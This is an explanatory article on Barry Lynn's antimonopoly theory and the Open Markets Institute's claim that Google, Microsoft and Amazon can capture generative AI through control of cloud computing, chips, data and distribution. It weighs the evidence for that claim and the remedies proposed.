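# Barry Lynn's argument that AI entrenches the Google, Microsoft and Amazon monopolies

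## Who Barry Lynn is and the theory of monopoly he applies to AI

Barry Lynn is an American journalist who directs the Open Markets Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against monopoly. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has argued, notably in a 2023 report he co-wrote, that Google, Microsoft and Amazon can capture generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code on request. In his view, the three companies already control much of what AI developers need, including data centres, chips, data and ways to reach users. He thinks their capture of AI would endanger democracy, journalism and open markets.

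Lynn developed the theory behind this argument well before generative AI existed. He based it on semiconductor factories, poultry farms and, above all, the book trade. Much of the disagreement about his view of AI is about this underlying theory.

### Career, books and the break with New America

Lynn grew up in Miami, studied at Columbia and spent six years as a correspondent in South America and the Caribbean. He then ran Global Business, a magazine for executives deciding what to outsource and where to move their factories. In September 1999 an earthquake in Taiwan interrupted shipments of semiconductors, and within days factories in California, Texas, Germany and Japan shut down. Lynn recalls in Washington Monthly's *Resurrecting the Rebel Alliance* (2025) that the chip foundries had escaped damage and most of the factories reopened within two weeks, but he was alarmed that so much of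 the world's capacity to make high-end chips was now in one place. Government economists assured him that the concentration could not be as extreme as engineers had told him, and he came to believe that their training had left them unable to see it.

His first book, *End of the Line* (2005), warned that this industrial system was fragile. *Cornered* (2010) is about monopoly in the American economy and was inspired by Louis Brandeis, the lawyer and Supreme Court justice who fought the trusts of the early twentieth century. *Liberty from All Masters* (2020) is largely a history of the antimonopoly tradition, the view that law should disperse private economic power to protect liberty and self-government as well as to lower prices. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found the book persuasive but short on practical steps.

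The books drew a small group of allies. Prospect's *Could this idea save the Democrats?* (2026) describes Lynn as the founding father of the new antimonopoly movement. Lina Khan worked with him early in her career and later chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in the same years, joined their discussions.

At that time Lynn's team was a programme within New America, a Washington think tank. Google, Eric Schmidt (then executive chairman of Google's parent company) and Schmidt's family foundation had given New America $21 million since 1999, according to TheBlaze's *Liberal think tank cuts ties with researcher who criticized Google* (2017). In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for abusing its dominance, and Lynn praised the decision on New America's website. Schmidt emailed New America's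 president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, to say he was unhappy with the piece, according to the New York Times report cited in Henry Farrell's *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee who criticized Google*. Slaughter soon told Lynn that his programme and New America must part ways. In an email quoted in Truthdig's *Google Critic Ousted From Google-Funded Think Tank*, she told Lynn that he was "imperiling the institution as a whole" and denied that what he had written or researched was the reason for the split.

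Slaughter (2017), in *New America's Response to the New York Times*, called the implication that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false". She wrote that Google had known the programme's position for more than ten years, and that she had spent two months trying to help Lynn turn the programme into an independent body. She attributed the expulsion to his repeated refusal to meet New America's standards of openness and collegiality. Schmidt also denied that his displeasure had played any part. The money and the timing make donor pressure plausible but do not prove it. Lynn and his team left and founded the Open Markets Institute the same year.

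### Monopoly as private government

Lynn's theory of monopoly starts from power, whereas textbook economics treats monopoly mainly as a problem of price, in which a seller without rivals charges more and produces less than sellers in a competitive market would. In *Killing the Competition*, an essay for Harper's Magazine, Lynn (2012) called the monopolisation of markets "first and foremost a political crisis" because it restores private government. He describes an open market as one with many buyers as well as many sellers, prices that everyone can see, and roughly the same price for everyone on a given day. He thinks of citizens chiefly as producers because people who can take their goods or labour elsewhere can also say what they think. In an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, he told Andy Fitch that early Americans went to market as sellers and that their descendants learned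 to see themselves as consumers.

The 2012 essay gives a detailed example of dependence. Some 400 farmers in and around a West Virginia valley raised chickens for a plant owned by the Brazilian meat company JBS. They had to get their chicks and feed from the company, which ranked them against one another. On one day it paid the top-ranked grower 63 per cent more per pound than the bottom-ranked one. A grower named Mike Weaver told Lynn that his ranking fell from near the top to near the bottom after he spoke at two government hearings in 2010. Weaver admitted he could prove nothing, since the farmers could not even check the scales.

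Weaver's story shows how a gatekeeper, a company that others must go through to reach customers, information or an essential service, can hold power over people by treating them differently from one another. It also shows why the theory is hard to test, because if Weaver was right, an outsider could not tell JBS's punishment from a run of poor flocks.

Lynn's favourite comparison for such power is King James I of England, who prided himself on his ability to "make and unmake" his subjects. The king granted licences and access to trade to men he favoured, and those who crossed him, or merely bored him, could lose everything. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *From King James to Google*, Lynn explained that liberal democracy began with the fight to take this discretion away, so that people could know that their property was safe and that the state would treat them all alike. He thinks that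 Google and Amazon, and in certain ways Facebook and Microsoft, hold a similar power within the realms they control, as he had just argued in a second Harper's essay. Senator John Sherman used the same image in 1890, when he told Congress that "we should not endure a King over the production, transportation, and sale" of necessities. Pluralistic's *We Should Not Endure a King* (2022) opens with this passage.

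The comparison holds only as a claim about discretion, since Amazon cannot imprison anyone and a merchant who leaves it keeps any other customers. If a business has no other practical way to reach its customers, the company that controls the route can ruin that business without giving a reason. How far this is true of a given company depends on how good the alternatives are, which varies from market to market.

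### The non-discrimination rule

Lynn's main remedy for this kind of power is the non-discrimination rule, which requires the owner of an essential network to serve everyone on the same terms. He traces it to the Statute of Monopolies of 1624, in which Parliament limited the king's power to grant exclusive trading rights. He treats the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 as its chief American form. Railroads then gave favoured shippers secret rebates, so a refiner or farmer who paid the full rate could lose business to a rival who paid less. Congress forbade unjust discrimination between customers who received a like service under similar conditions, and set up a commission to enforce this. The Mann-Elkins Act extended the system to communications networks in 1910. In Lynn's blunter paraphrase, everyone gets the same service at the same price, and rich people wait in line behind poor people.

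Lynn told Hendrix that the Sherman Act of 1890, the basic American antitrust law, "stood on top of" the 1887 Act. This describes the two statutes loosely. The Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation and agreements in restraint of trade, but courts have generally read it as leaving a company free to choose whom it deals with, which is one reason Lynn needs the older law. His point is that equal treatment should come first, followed by the question of whether the company should stay in one piece. The practical reason he gave Fitch is that cutting Google's search engine or Amazon's delivery network into ten parts might destroy much of its value to the public, so a rule about conduct suits such networks better than a break-up. He does not present the early laws as a complete success, and writes in the Washington Monthly essay that Congress rebuilt an adequate system only after the election of 1912,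 when it passed the Clayton Act and created the Federal Trade Commission.

Historians give this account mixed support. *Reframing the Monopoly Question*, an essay on the American tradition, agrees with Lynn that antimonopolists long cared more about the rules of the game than about any particular company, and counts size as only one of the dangers they saw. Phenomenal World's *After Antitrust* (2025) argues that today's antimonopolists misread the New Deal by dwelling on the fight against big firms, when the government was also regulating prices and wages across entire industries. Lynn treats the New Deal's early experiment with industry-wide cartels as a failure that the antimonopoly phase corrected.

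### Amazon and the book trade

Lynn said in the 2024 interview that most of the Open Markets Institute's analysis of large technology companies grew out of one model, dating from 2009, of how Amazon runs its bookselling platform. He chose books because they are easy to picture. They carry ideas from an author to a reader, and they are objects whose movement one can follow.

In the mid-1970s the four largest American bookselling chains together accounted for little more than 10 per cent of book sales. By 2012, according to Lynn, Amazon alone had more than 20 per cent of the book market, and the company put its 2010 share of e-books at between 70 and 80 per cent. Lynn attributes much of this to selling below cost. Amazon wanted to sell every e-book for $9.99 or less and lost money on many of them, which drew readers to its store and weakened its competitors. Publishers then had to sell through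 Amazon to reach those readers.

Macmillan, one of the largest publishers, challenged the arrangement in January 2010 by claiming the right to set the prices of its own e-books. When the talks stalled, Amazon switched off the buttons customers used to order Macmillan titles, including printed books. It had already done the same to two small publishers, Ten Speed Press and Melville House. Amazon restored the buttons after more than a week and let publishers set the prices of their e-books, but not of their printed books.

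Macmillan won on the point in dispute. Lynn thinks Amazon got what it wanted anyway, because every publisher had now seen what it could do. He reports that the chief executive of one of the biggest publishers called Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, reckless and dangerous, and that the head of a small publisher called him a bully. Neither man would be named. Such fear is good evidence that publishers depended on Amazon, but weaker evidence of how Amazon uses its position from day to day. Amazon also gave way on e-book prices in the Macmillan dispute, which Lynn described in 2012 as its most public showdown with a publisher up to then.

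Lynn extends the model from trade to speech. He told Hendrix that Amazon uses the data it collects about every reader to manipulate what people read, favouring some viewpoints over others. He gave no example of a viewpoint that had suffered, so this part of his argument rests on what Amazon is able to do. He expressed the same worry about the news in a 2020 interview with ProMarket, a website on competition policy, where he said that Google, Facebook and Amazon can manipulate what passes "between the reporter and the voter, between the author and the reader".

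### The consumer welfare standard

The Macmillan dispute looks very different under the consumer welfare standard, which judges business conduct mainly by its effect on consumers, especially through prices and output. Under this standard, a $9.99 e-book benefits readers, and a joint effort by publishers to raise the price is the more likely offence. The Justice Department took this view in April 2012, when it sued Apple and five publishers, including Macmillan, for conspiring to raise e-book prices. A federal court ruled against Apple the following year.

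The legal scholar Robert Bork made the best-known case for the standard in a 1978 book, and the Reagan administration turned it into policy. Its defenders reasonably argue that a company that grows by selling better or cheaper goods helps its customers even as it hurts its rivals, and that a law shielding those rivals makes the customers pay for it. A single goal also limits judges' discretion. A court that must protect small firms, democracy and low prices has no agreed way to weigh them against each other, so its rulings may follow the judge's sympathies. The standard can also cover more than price, since lower quality and slower innovation harm consumers too.

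Lynn told Fitch that Bork and his allies wanted to overthrow antimonopoly law and in effect worked for would-be monopolists. Even if he were right about their motives, that would not answer their argument. His better objection is that the standard can miss harm to people who sell, write or report when the buyer is content. Khan made a related point in a 2017 essay that treated Amazon's low prices as a means of gaining dominance. Still, courts have been able to apply current law to services that are free to users. Hendrix (2026) notes in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* that two federal judges have found Google to be an illegal monopolist, one in search and one in advertising technology, though neither broke the company up.

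The choice of standard matters a lot for AI. Someone who judges by consumer welfare will count cheap, fast-improving chatbots heavily in the industry's favour. Lynn would still be concerned if their developers had to go through one of three companies to obtain computing power or reach the public.

### The layers of the AI supply chain

The AI supply chain consists of the layers a company needs to offer an AI product. A gatekeeper can arise at any layer.

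- Chips are the specialised processors that perform the calculations. Nvidia is the leading designer, Google and Amazon also design their own, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones.
- Cloud computing is computing power and storage rented from another company's data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest cloud businesses.
- Data means the text, images, code and records of human behaviour from which developers build their systems.
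- Models are the trained systems themselves. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run; the developer of a closed model keeps them and sells access.
- Applications are the products that people actually use, such as a chatbot or a programming assistant. Their makers may own a model or pay for access to someone else's.
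- Distribution covers the routes by which a product reaches users, such as browsers, phones, search engines and office software. A good position is worth a great deal: Lynn put Google's payments to Apple for being the default search engine on iPhones at more than $20 billion.

Google operates in all six layers, so a start-up that rents Google's computers may be competing with Google's own model. The owner of a platform can favour its own products over those of rivals that depend on the platform, a practice called self-preferencing. A non-discrimination rule would forbid this without breaking up the company. Structural separation would remove the motive by forcing the company to sell or split off a business so that it no longer competes with its own customers.

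## How control of cloud, chips, data and distribution is said to capture AI

The Open Markets Institute's report *AI in the Public Interest*, which Lynn wrote with his colleagues Max von Thun and Karina Montoya, sets out how the three companies could capture generative AI. They published it on 15 November 2023, just under a year after ChatGPT appeared. Their main claim is that a few technology giants had already positioned themselves to control the future of AI by exploiting their monopolies in older markets and drawing other companies into investments and partnerships.

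At each layer of the supply chain, an AI developer may have to rely on a company that sells AI products of its own. Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made this point at an event for the report's launch, saying that everyone in the room could think of companies that had the models, data, computing power and user interfaces all at once (Iyer, *The AI Supply Chain*, 2023). In *Allowing big tech to monopolize AI is risky business*, Price (2023) summarises the view of Lynn and his co-authors that control of "upstream" infrastructure lets the giants spot and suppress potential rivals, and steer the "downstream" businesses that depend on it.

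A company can capture AI through its control of a layer, such as cloud or chips, only if developers lack a good alternative and the company gains more by exploiting them than by simply selling to them. There is plenty of evidence that developers depend on Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but much less that the three companies have used this dependence against them.

### Cloud computing

The cloud is central to the argument because training a large model takes more computing power than most start-ups could buy. Lynn, von Thun and Montoya wrote that Google, Amazon and Microsoft controlled over two-thirds of a global cloud market with $600 billion in annual revenue.

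Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 61 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, slightly less than the 63 per cent that the analyst firm Synergy Research Group gave a year earlier in *Cloud Market Share Trends*. Amazon had 26 per cent, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to Synergy figures reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives a combined share of 67 per cent for the second quarter, but the individual shares in the same article add up to 63 per cent.

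The $600 billion figure is harder to accept. The market Synergy measures doubled in two years to $168 billion a quarter in 2026, which implies it was worth only about $340 billion a year in late 2024. The larger figure in the 2023 report probably included other services, such as software that customers use online, and the three companies may not have had two-thirds of those.

Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in a year, and Google's rose by three. Some of the newcomers are AI companies. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, has 3 per cent of the market, and Anthropic and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, have 2 per cent each. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. These shares cover spending by every kind of business, including banks and hospitals, so they are only a rough guide to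 who controls the machines that can train a large model.

The best evidence on how developers come to depend on the cloud is from the FTC. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The report quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that the figure would rise to $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft's capital spending was $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI. Start-ups cannot match that spending, so they rent computing infrastructure instead. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, counted ten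 generative AI start-ups in *The real winners of the AI Race* that relied on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the infrastructure to train and run their models.

A cloud company could exploit this by raising its prices, giving its own AI teams first access to scarce machines, or watching which customers grow fastest and copying them. The FTC's staff found signs of scarcity and unequal terms. In an internal document that the FTC quotes, an employee of one cloud company complained that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its AI chips, and that steep discounts were leading them to hoard. These discounts resemble the rebates that railroads once gave to favoured shippers. But the employee was describing a problem for the company, and sellers in many industries give discounts to big buyers, so the document is not evidence of a plan to deprive rivals of chips.

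The clearest cases of a cloud company cutting off a customer come from outside AI. The Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) mentions that Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks after pressure from a US senator, and suspended Parler, a right-wing social network, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Neither organisation was competing with Amazon, so the cases are weak evidence of how it would treat a rival in AI.

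### Chips and the problem of Nvidia

Nvidia's position in AI chips is an obvious difficulty for an argument about Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Lynn, von Thun and Montoya acknowledged that the company had a "near monopoly designing chips used to train large-scale AI models". The institute's submission puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI developers use, at 90 per cent. That figure excludes the other types of AI chip that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

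Part of Nvidia's hold comes from software. Developers program its chips through a platform called CUDA, which works only with Nvidia hardware, so a developer who switches to another company's chips may have to rewrite and retest a lot of code. Nvidia estimated in May 2023 that four million developers were using CUDA.

This lets Nvidia charge high prices. In February 2026, the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chip costs $6,400 to produce and sells for up to $40,000. Some of the difference pays for research and design, so it is not all monopoly profit, but a company with close competitors would struggle to keep such a margin.

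Google, Microsoft and Amazon also depend on Nvidia for chips. Nvidia in turn relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which had 90 per cent of the market for making these chips, according to the 2023 report. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, warns that the makers of the photolithography machines that chipmakers use to print circuits onto chips could also charge monopoly prices. OpenAI, for example, ran ChatGPT on Microsoft's computers, which used chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

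The three cloud companies are trying to reduce their dependence by designing their own chips. Amazon paid a reported $370 million in 2015 for Annapurna Labs, which now designs its Trainium chips. Google has its Tensor Processing Units, and Microsoft was developing a chip called Maia when the FTC's staff wrote their report. At that time the chips were not for sale, and developers could only rent them through the designing company's cloud.

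The institute's newsletter calls the result an "unenviable choice" for developers, who can either pay Nvidia's prices or commit to one cloud company's chip and then depend on a single supplier. An economist might call the same situation competition, since Nvidia now faces three very rich challengers. Both descriptions can be right at different times, because a developer has a real choice before it commits to a chip but much less of one after its engineers have spent a year adapting their software.

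Nvidia also has an interest in keeping other cloud companies in business, because they give it more buyers. CoreWeave, for example, built its business on renting out Nvidia's chips. Tech Policy Press' *Nvidia is building a shield of concentrated power* treats Nvidia as a power in its own right, able to influence what others build. The evidence on chips therefore supports Lynn's general worry about concentration better than his focus on Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

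### Data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text. Meta trained Llama 3, an open-weight model it released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The FTC's staff calculated that this is equivalent to about 112 million novels. Developers took much of their early material from the public web, and by 2024 they had already used a large part of it. New web pages may increasingly contain AI-written text, and training on such text can make a model worse.

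This makes fresh human writing more valuable, and companies that run large platforms have a private supply. Google has YouTube and records of people's searches. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and GitHub, where programmers store their code, and Amazon knows what its customers buy and read. A rival without a platform must license similar material or do without it. The platform's owner can refuse, ask a high price, or keep the best data for its own models.

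It is unclear how much this data advantage matters, and the FTC's staff listed the question among those they had not answered. The advantage is also not limited to Lynn's three companies, since Meta trained models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic built their early models without a large platform, mostly from material collected from the web or licensed. Data looks like a real advantage, but less of a bottleneck than computing power.

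### Distribution

A developer with a good model still needs distribution. Google controls the Android phone system, the Chrome browser and the leading search engine. Microsoft controls Windows and the office software that many employers provide. Either can offer its own assistant to people while they write a document or look something up. A rival has to persuade those people to go elsewhere, and may need Google's or Microsoft's permission to read users' files and email.

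Amazon's main strength here is with business customers. All three companies run online catalogues where their cloud customers can choose AI models, some made by the cloud company and some by others. SOMO counted nine start-ups that sold their models through the platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The start-ups reach buyers they would struggle to find alone, which is why the FTC's staff described these arrangements as a possible path to growth. The catalogue's owner can also favour its own model by listing it first or making it cheaper to use with its other services. The staff asked how cloud companies might steer customers in this way, but did not report that any had done so.

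Of the four mechanisms, distribution is the closest to Lynn's account of Amazon and the book trade. Macmillan already had books that people wanted to buy, but Amazon could still hurt it by removing the buy buttons from those books' pages.

### What Amazon gained from investing in Anthropic

Lynn and his co-authors saw partnerships as a way for established monopolies to extend their control into AI. Amazon's deal with Anthropic shows how this could work. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic and announced another $4 billion in November 2024. It said then that Anthropic would use Amazon's cloud business as its "primary training partner", as well as its "primary cloud provider", and would use Amazon's chips "to train and deploy its future foundation models".

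Part of the money therefore returned to Amazon as sales. The FTC's staff found that the partnerships required developers to spend "a large portion" of the investment on the investor's cloud, which they called circular spending. The staff did not publish the portion for each deal. If it were half, for example, $4 billion of Amazon's $8 billion would come back as revenue. Amazon would have to pay for the electricity and machines, but it would still hold the stake it bought with the full $8 billion. The staff suggested that cloud companies may use such terms to limit their possible losses on an investment.

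The partnerships also gave the investors rights that an ordinary supplier would not have. According to the staff, these included equity in the developer, a share of some of its revenue, rights to be consulted, and in some cases exclusive or preferential treatment. Investors could get access to the developer's intellectual property and to data about its finances and customers. Engineers from one company could work inside the other. Because the staff pooled their findings to protect trade secrets, the report does not show exactly which rights Amazon obtained.

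Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by October 2024. According to the institute's February 2026 newsletter, Microsoft owned 27 per cent of OpenAI and had rights to the intellectual property in ChatGPT until 2032.

The information may be worth as much to the investor as the shares. One cloud company described what it learned from its partner as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". In another internal document that the FTC quotes, the writer warned that waiting for the company's own models to mature would mean missing out on important know-how, and said a partnership would let it "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining them. This fits Lynn's account well, because the company planned to learn from a developer while building models that might compete with the developer's.

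The FTC's staff also found that several partnerships restricted the AI developer's dealings with other cloud companies, and that moving to different chips or a different cloud could take a long time. In the FTC's announcement, its chair, Lina Khan, said that such deals "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of things they need. Her staff were more cautious. They wrote mostly about what might happen, used documents that went up to September 2024, and did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. Britain's competition authority investigated Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and closed both cases.

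Anthropic also had more bargaining power than a captured company would have. Google had invested $2.55 billion in it by the time of the FTC report and owned 14 per cent of it by February 2026. A developer with two rival cloud companies among its investors can use their rivalry to seek better terms from each. But both investors sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's.

Within days of the 2023 report, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered to hire him. Iyer described news that Microsoft "may have effectively 'acquired'" OpenAI as a result. Altman soon returned to OpenAI, so no takeover happened. But Microsoft could credibly offer to hire OpenAI's staff because it already had the computers they needed, and few other companies could have done the same.

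### From infrastructure to AI agents

Lynn's colleagues have developed the argument since 2023, and most of the later publications do not carry his name. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024), published in October with support from the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, turned it into a plan for competition authorities. Von Thun and Hanley examined computing power, data and other inputs one at a time, and identified practices for regulators to stop, including exclusive partnerships and self-preferencing. They also left the outcome more open. The 2023 report had described companies already in position to control AI, but a year later the Open Markets Institute wrote of a crossroads, with one path leading to a market with many public and private developers.

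In March 2025 the institute sent a submission, in its own name, to the Trump White House, which was preparing a plan to secure American dominance in AI. The institute made its case in terms the administration might accept, arguing that monopoly hurts innovation and national security. It said the three companies held two-thirds of the cloud market and called their partnerships "de facto mergers". It also pointed to deals in which a large company hires a start-up's leading staff without buying the start-up. Microsoft had done this with Inflection in 2024, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI, and each also paid to license the start-up's technology.

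In *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, published by the Open Markets Institute in May 2025, Von Thun and Claire Lavin argued that whoever controls the cloud can steer every technology that depends on it, including AI. They wanted governments to regulate the cloud like a utility.

The newest version of the argument starts at the consumer end of the supply chain. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, is about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a table or buying groceries. George Colville, who worked on the report, explained its argument in a Tech Policy Press article, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026). He writes that developers want an agent to become the single point through which a person shops, reads the news and deals with the government. Shops and publishers would then have to reach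 customers through the agent, and its owner could charge them commissions or favour those that paid.

Colville thinks established companies have a head start because an agent is more useful when it can work with a person's email, calendar and files. The article's survey of 29 Google and 18 Microsoft products records whether each one promotes the company's assistant or shares data with it. A new developer would have to ask its competitors for similar access.

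The agents report changes the list of companies in the argument. Colville names Google, Meta and Microsoft as using their existing power to promote their agents, and says little about Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released personal agents. If one of their agents became the main gateway, the gatekeeper would be a company that earlier versions of the argument had treated as a dependent. Colville accepts that the danger is much smaller if people can easily switch agents. That will depend on whether they can take their data and connected accounts with them. There is little evidence yet either way, because consumer agents have been widely available only since mid-2026.

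## What Lynn says is at stake, and the remedies he proposes

The Open Markets Institute's summary of the 2023 report lists misinformation, online addiction, lower pay for creative work and more surveillance for advertising, in addition to the dangers to democracy, journalism and open markets. Lynn and his co-authors wanted regulators, who have limited resources, to deal first with threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions, and to use existing laws where possible before seeking new ones.

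### Democracy and the "private state"

Lynn developed his case about democracy in "The Antitrust Revolution", the cover story of Harper's in October 2024. In a passage quoted in the Open Markets Institute's *The Antitrust Revolution* (2024), he writes that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple "have erected a private state over us". He means that they can reward and punish people much as King James could, without the legal limits that now bind governments. For example, a search company can move a newspaper down its results without telling anyone why, while an American official who wants to silence the newspaper has to get past the courts. Lynn thinks most leading economists and legal scholars miss this kind of power because they learned from neoliberalism not to look for it.

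AI could make such power harder to notice. A reader can see that a newspaper is missing from a search engine's list of sources, but may never learn what an assistant left out of its single answer. As with Amazon and books, this part of Lynn's case rests on what the companies can do.

Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, Lynn told Hendrix that a Trump victory would lead "almost inevitably" to "a blending together of the state and the private corporate estates" that run communications and commerce. He imagined Trump taking control of X, Facebook and Google and making them work for him, and called this fascism. Lynn did not claim to know whether the politicians or the corporations would end up in charge, only that there would be a dangerous boss. Days after Trump won, he wrote in the Open Markets Institute's newsletter that it was hard to find any silver lining.

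Some of what followed fits the warning. By November 2026 the federal government owned shares in 40 companies, and *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes these stakes as bids for control, rather than rescues like past bailouts. But owning shares gives the government much less power than deciding what a search engine displays, and Trump's Justice Department continued the government's cases against Google. The warning is also difficult to test, because Lynn would count it as fulfilled if either the president or the companies came to dominate the other.

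### AI answers and the news

The harm to journalism is easier to measure. For years publishers let Google copy their pages because it sent them readers, who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. For many searches, Google now puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links, drawing on web pages that include publishers' articles. A reader who finds the answer in the summary has less reason to leave Google and open the article that the publisher paid to produce.

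Publishers that needed Google's traffic had to accept the summaries in AI Overviews. The settings that kept an article's text out of AI Overviews also removed the preview from its ordinary search listing, which made the listing less useful to readers.

The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, tracked what 900 adults did after Google searches in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary link in 15 per cent of visits to results pages without an AI summary and in 8 per cent of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

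Pew's comparison probably overstates the effect. Google shows summaries more often when people type full questions, and some of those people would have been satisfied with a short answer anyway. Google disputed the study's method. The results also cover every kind of website, and only about 5 per cent of the links in the summaries led to news sites.

Google search also sent news sites about a third less traffic in November 2025 than in November 2024, according to figures from the audience-measurement company Chartbeat that the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published in January 2026. The presidential election made American interest in the news unusually high in November 2024, and Google's rankings and readers' habits may have changed in other ways. Publishers have probably lost readers to AI answers, but neither set of figures shows how much revenue they lost as a result.

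Companies other than Google are also involved. The Atlantic announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, and Harper's Magazine (2024) objected that it let ChatGPT mine every word The Atlantic publishes online. Harper's compared the deal to the "monopolistic digital land grabs" of Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple. A publisher with such a deal at least gets something in return. But an AI company can draw readers away from news sites without owning a search engine or a cloud business, so this harm would continue even if Google, Microsoft and Amazon lost their power over AI.

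### Dependence and unequal terms

The cloud is not an open market in Lynn's sense, judging by the Open Markets Institute's 2025 report, which his colleagues wrote. According to Teachout's (2025) summary of the report in *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google use opaque pricing, charge customers different amounts for the same service and make it needlessly hard to switch. They also use their other products to bring in cloud customers. Microsoft's rivals, for example, have long complained that it costs more to run Microsoft's server software on their clouds than on Microsoft's own.

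The secrecy matters as much as the prices. An AI start-up that cannot see what others pay is in much the same position as the West Virginia chicken farmers. It may decide not to criticise its supplier or launch a competing product.

Dependence on a few companies also means that one failure can affect many customers at once. Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, warns that the collapse of Google, Microsoft or Amazon could close hospitals. The Open Markets Institute cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as an example. That outage began when CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to computers running Windows, many of them outside the cloud. It is therefore a better example of the risk of relying on one widely used piece of software than of the risk of a concentrated cloud market.

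### Remedies for dependence

The 2023 report proposes five main remedies. One of them, a ban on discrimination by gatekeepers in essential services, most directly addresses unequal terms and would also limit the power to punish critics. Under the ban, Amazon could not give a start-up worse access to chips for launching a rival product, and Google could not demote a newspaper for criticising it.

Deciding which customers are alike is difficult. A developer that rents 100,000 chips for three years costs less per chip to serve than one that rents 100 for a month, so a regulator would have to allow some discounts and forbid others. It would also have to judge whether Google's cloud business treats outside developers as well as it treats Google's own researchers, who do not pay for chips the way a customer does.

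Structural separation would make that second judgement unnecessary. Lynn and his co-authors wanted governments to take cloud computing out of the largest platforms' ownership and control, and to regulate it as a public utility. According to the Open Markets Institute's summary, *Engineering the Cloud Commons* proposes forcing the dominant companies to sell their cloud businesses, which would become independent companies. A dedicated regulator would audit and stress-test them, and ensure that customers could move their data and that everyone could buy on fair and open terms. Governments would also move some of their spending away from the three largest providers and pay for "public compute", which could hold sensitive public data or serve researchers, non-profits and start-ups.

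The plan fits Lynn's objection to breaking up large networks, because it would keep each cloud network whole under a new owner. The bigger problem is that an independent cloud company could not use the profits from Google's search engine or Amazon's shop to build data centres, so it might build more slowly or charge more. Customers might accept that in exchange for a supplier that did not compete with them, but it is unknown how many would.

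Lynn and his co-authors also wanted authorities to reverse the investments and partnerships through which gatekeepers try to control AI development, and to block similar deals in future. This would, for example, end Amazon's rights as an investor in Anthropic, which may give it influence and inside information. But Anthropic would still need enormous computing power, and might have to rent it from Amazon with less money. Undoing the partnerships would therefore help most if cloud companies already had to offer fair terms.

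### Platform data as public property

The 2023 report also calls for governments to treat the data that large platforms collect while providing essential services as "public in nature". Lynn gave Hendrix the example of traffic. Governments used to count cars to decide where to put a new lane or traffic light, and Google now collects far more detailed information from people's phones. Searches during the pandemic gave early warning of some of its effects. Lynn argues that information about how the public behaves as a whole belongs to the public, although Google keeps it private.

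His remedy has two parts. One is to open the data to researchers and other businesses, which would probably take years because somebody has to design institutions that can do it safely and fairly. The other is to bar Google from using the data, which he thinks the Justice Department and the courts "can do tomorrow". The bar is meant to protect democracy by stopping Google from using what it knows about people to manipulate them. Opening the data would do more for open markets, because rival AI developers could then learn from the same records.

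The quick part is less simple than Lynn suggests. He described it both as stopping Google from using the data "to manipulate people" and as denying it access to the data. A ban on manipulation would require a court to decide when a personalised search result becomes manipulative. A ban on access would be clearer, but it would damage services that people value, such as live traffic maps. Neither ban would remove what Google's AI models had already learned from the data. Lynn's claim that the public owns the data is also disputable, since the records describe individuals who may not want researchers or other companies to have them either.

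### Copyright and payment for news

Lynn's remedy for journalism is strict enforcement of copyright. If AI companies needed permission to use articles, publishers could refuse or ask for payment. The institute supported this on competition grounds in an October 2026 court brief about OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that AI companies that break copyright law gain an unfair advantage over competitors that follow the rules. The brief is listed by RSS Parrot's *Publications*, an automated relay of the institute's website. In November the institute's media centre asked the European Commission to make AI training depend on consent.

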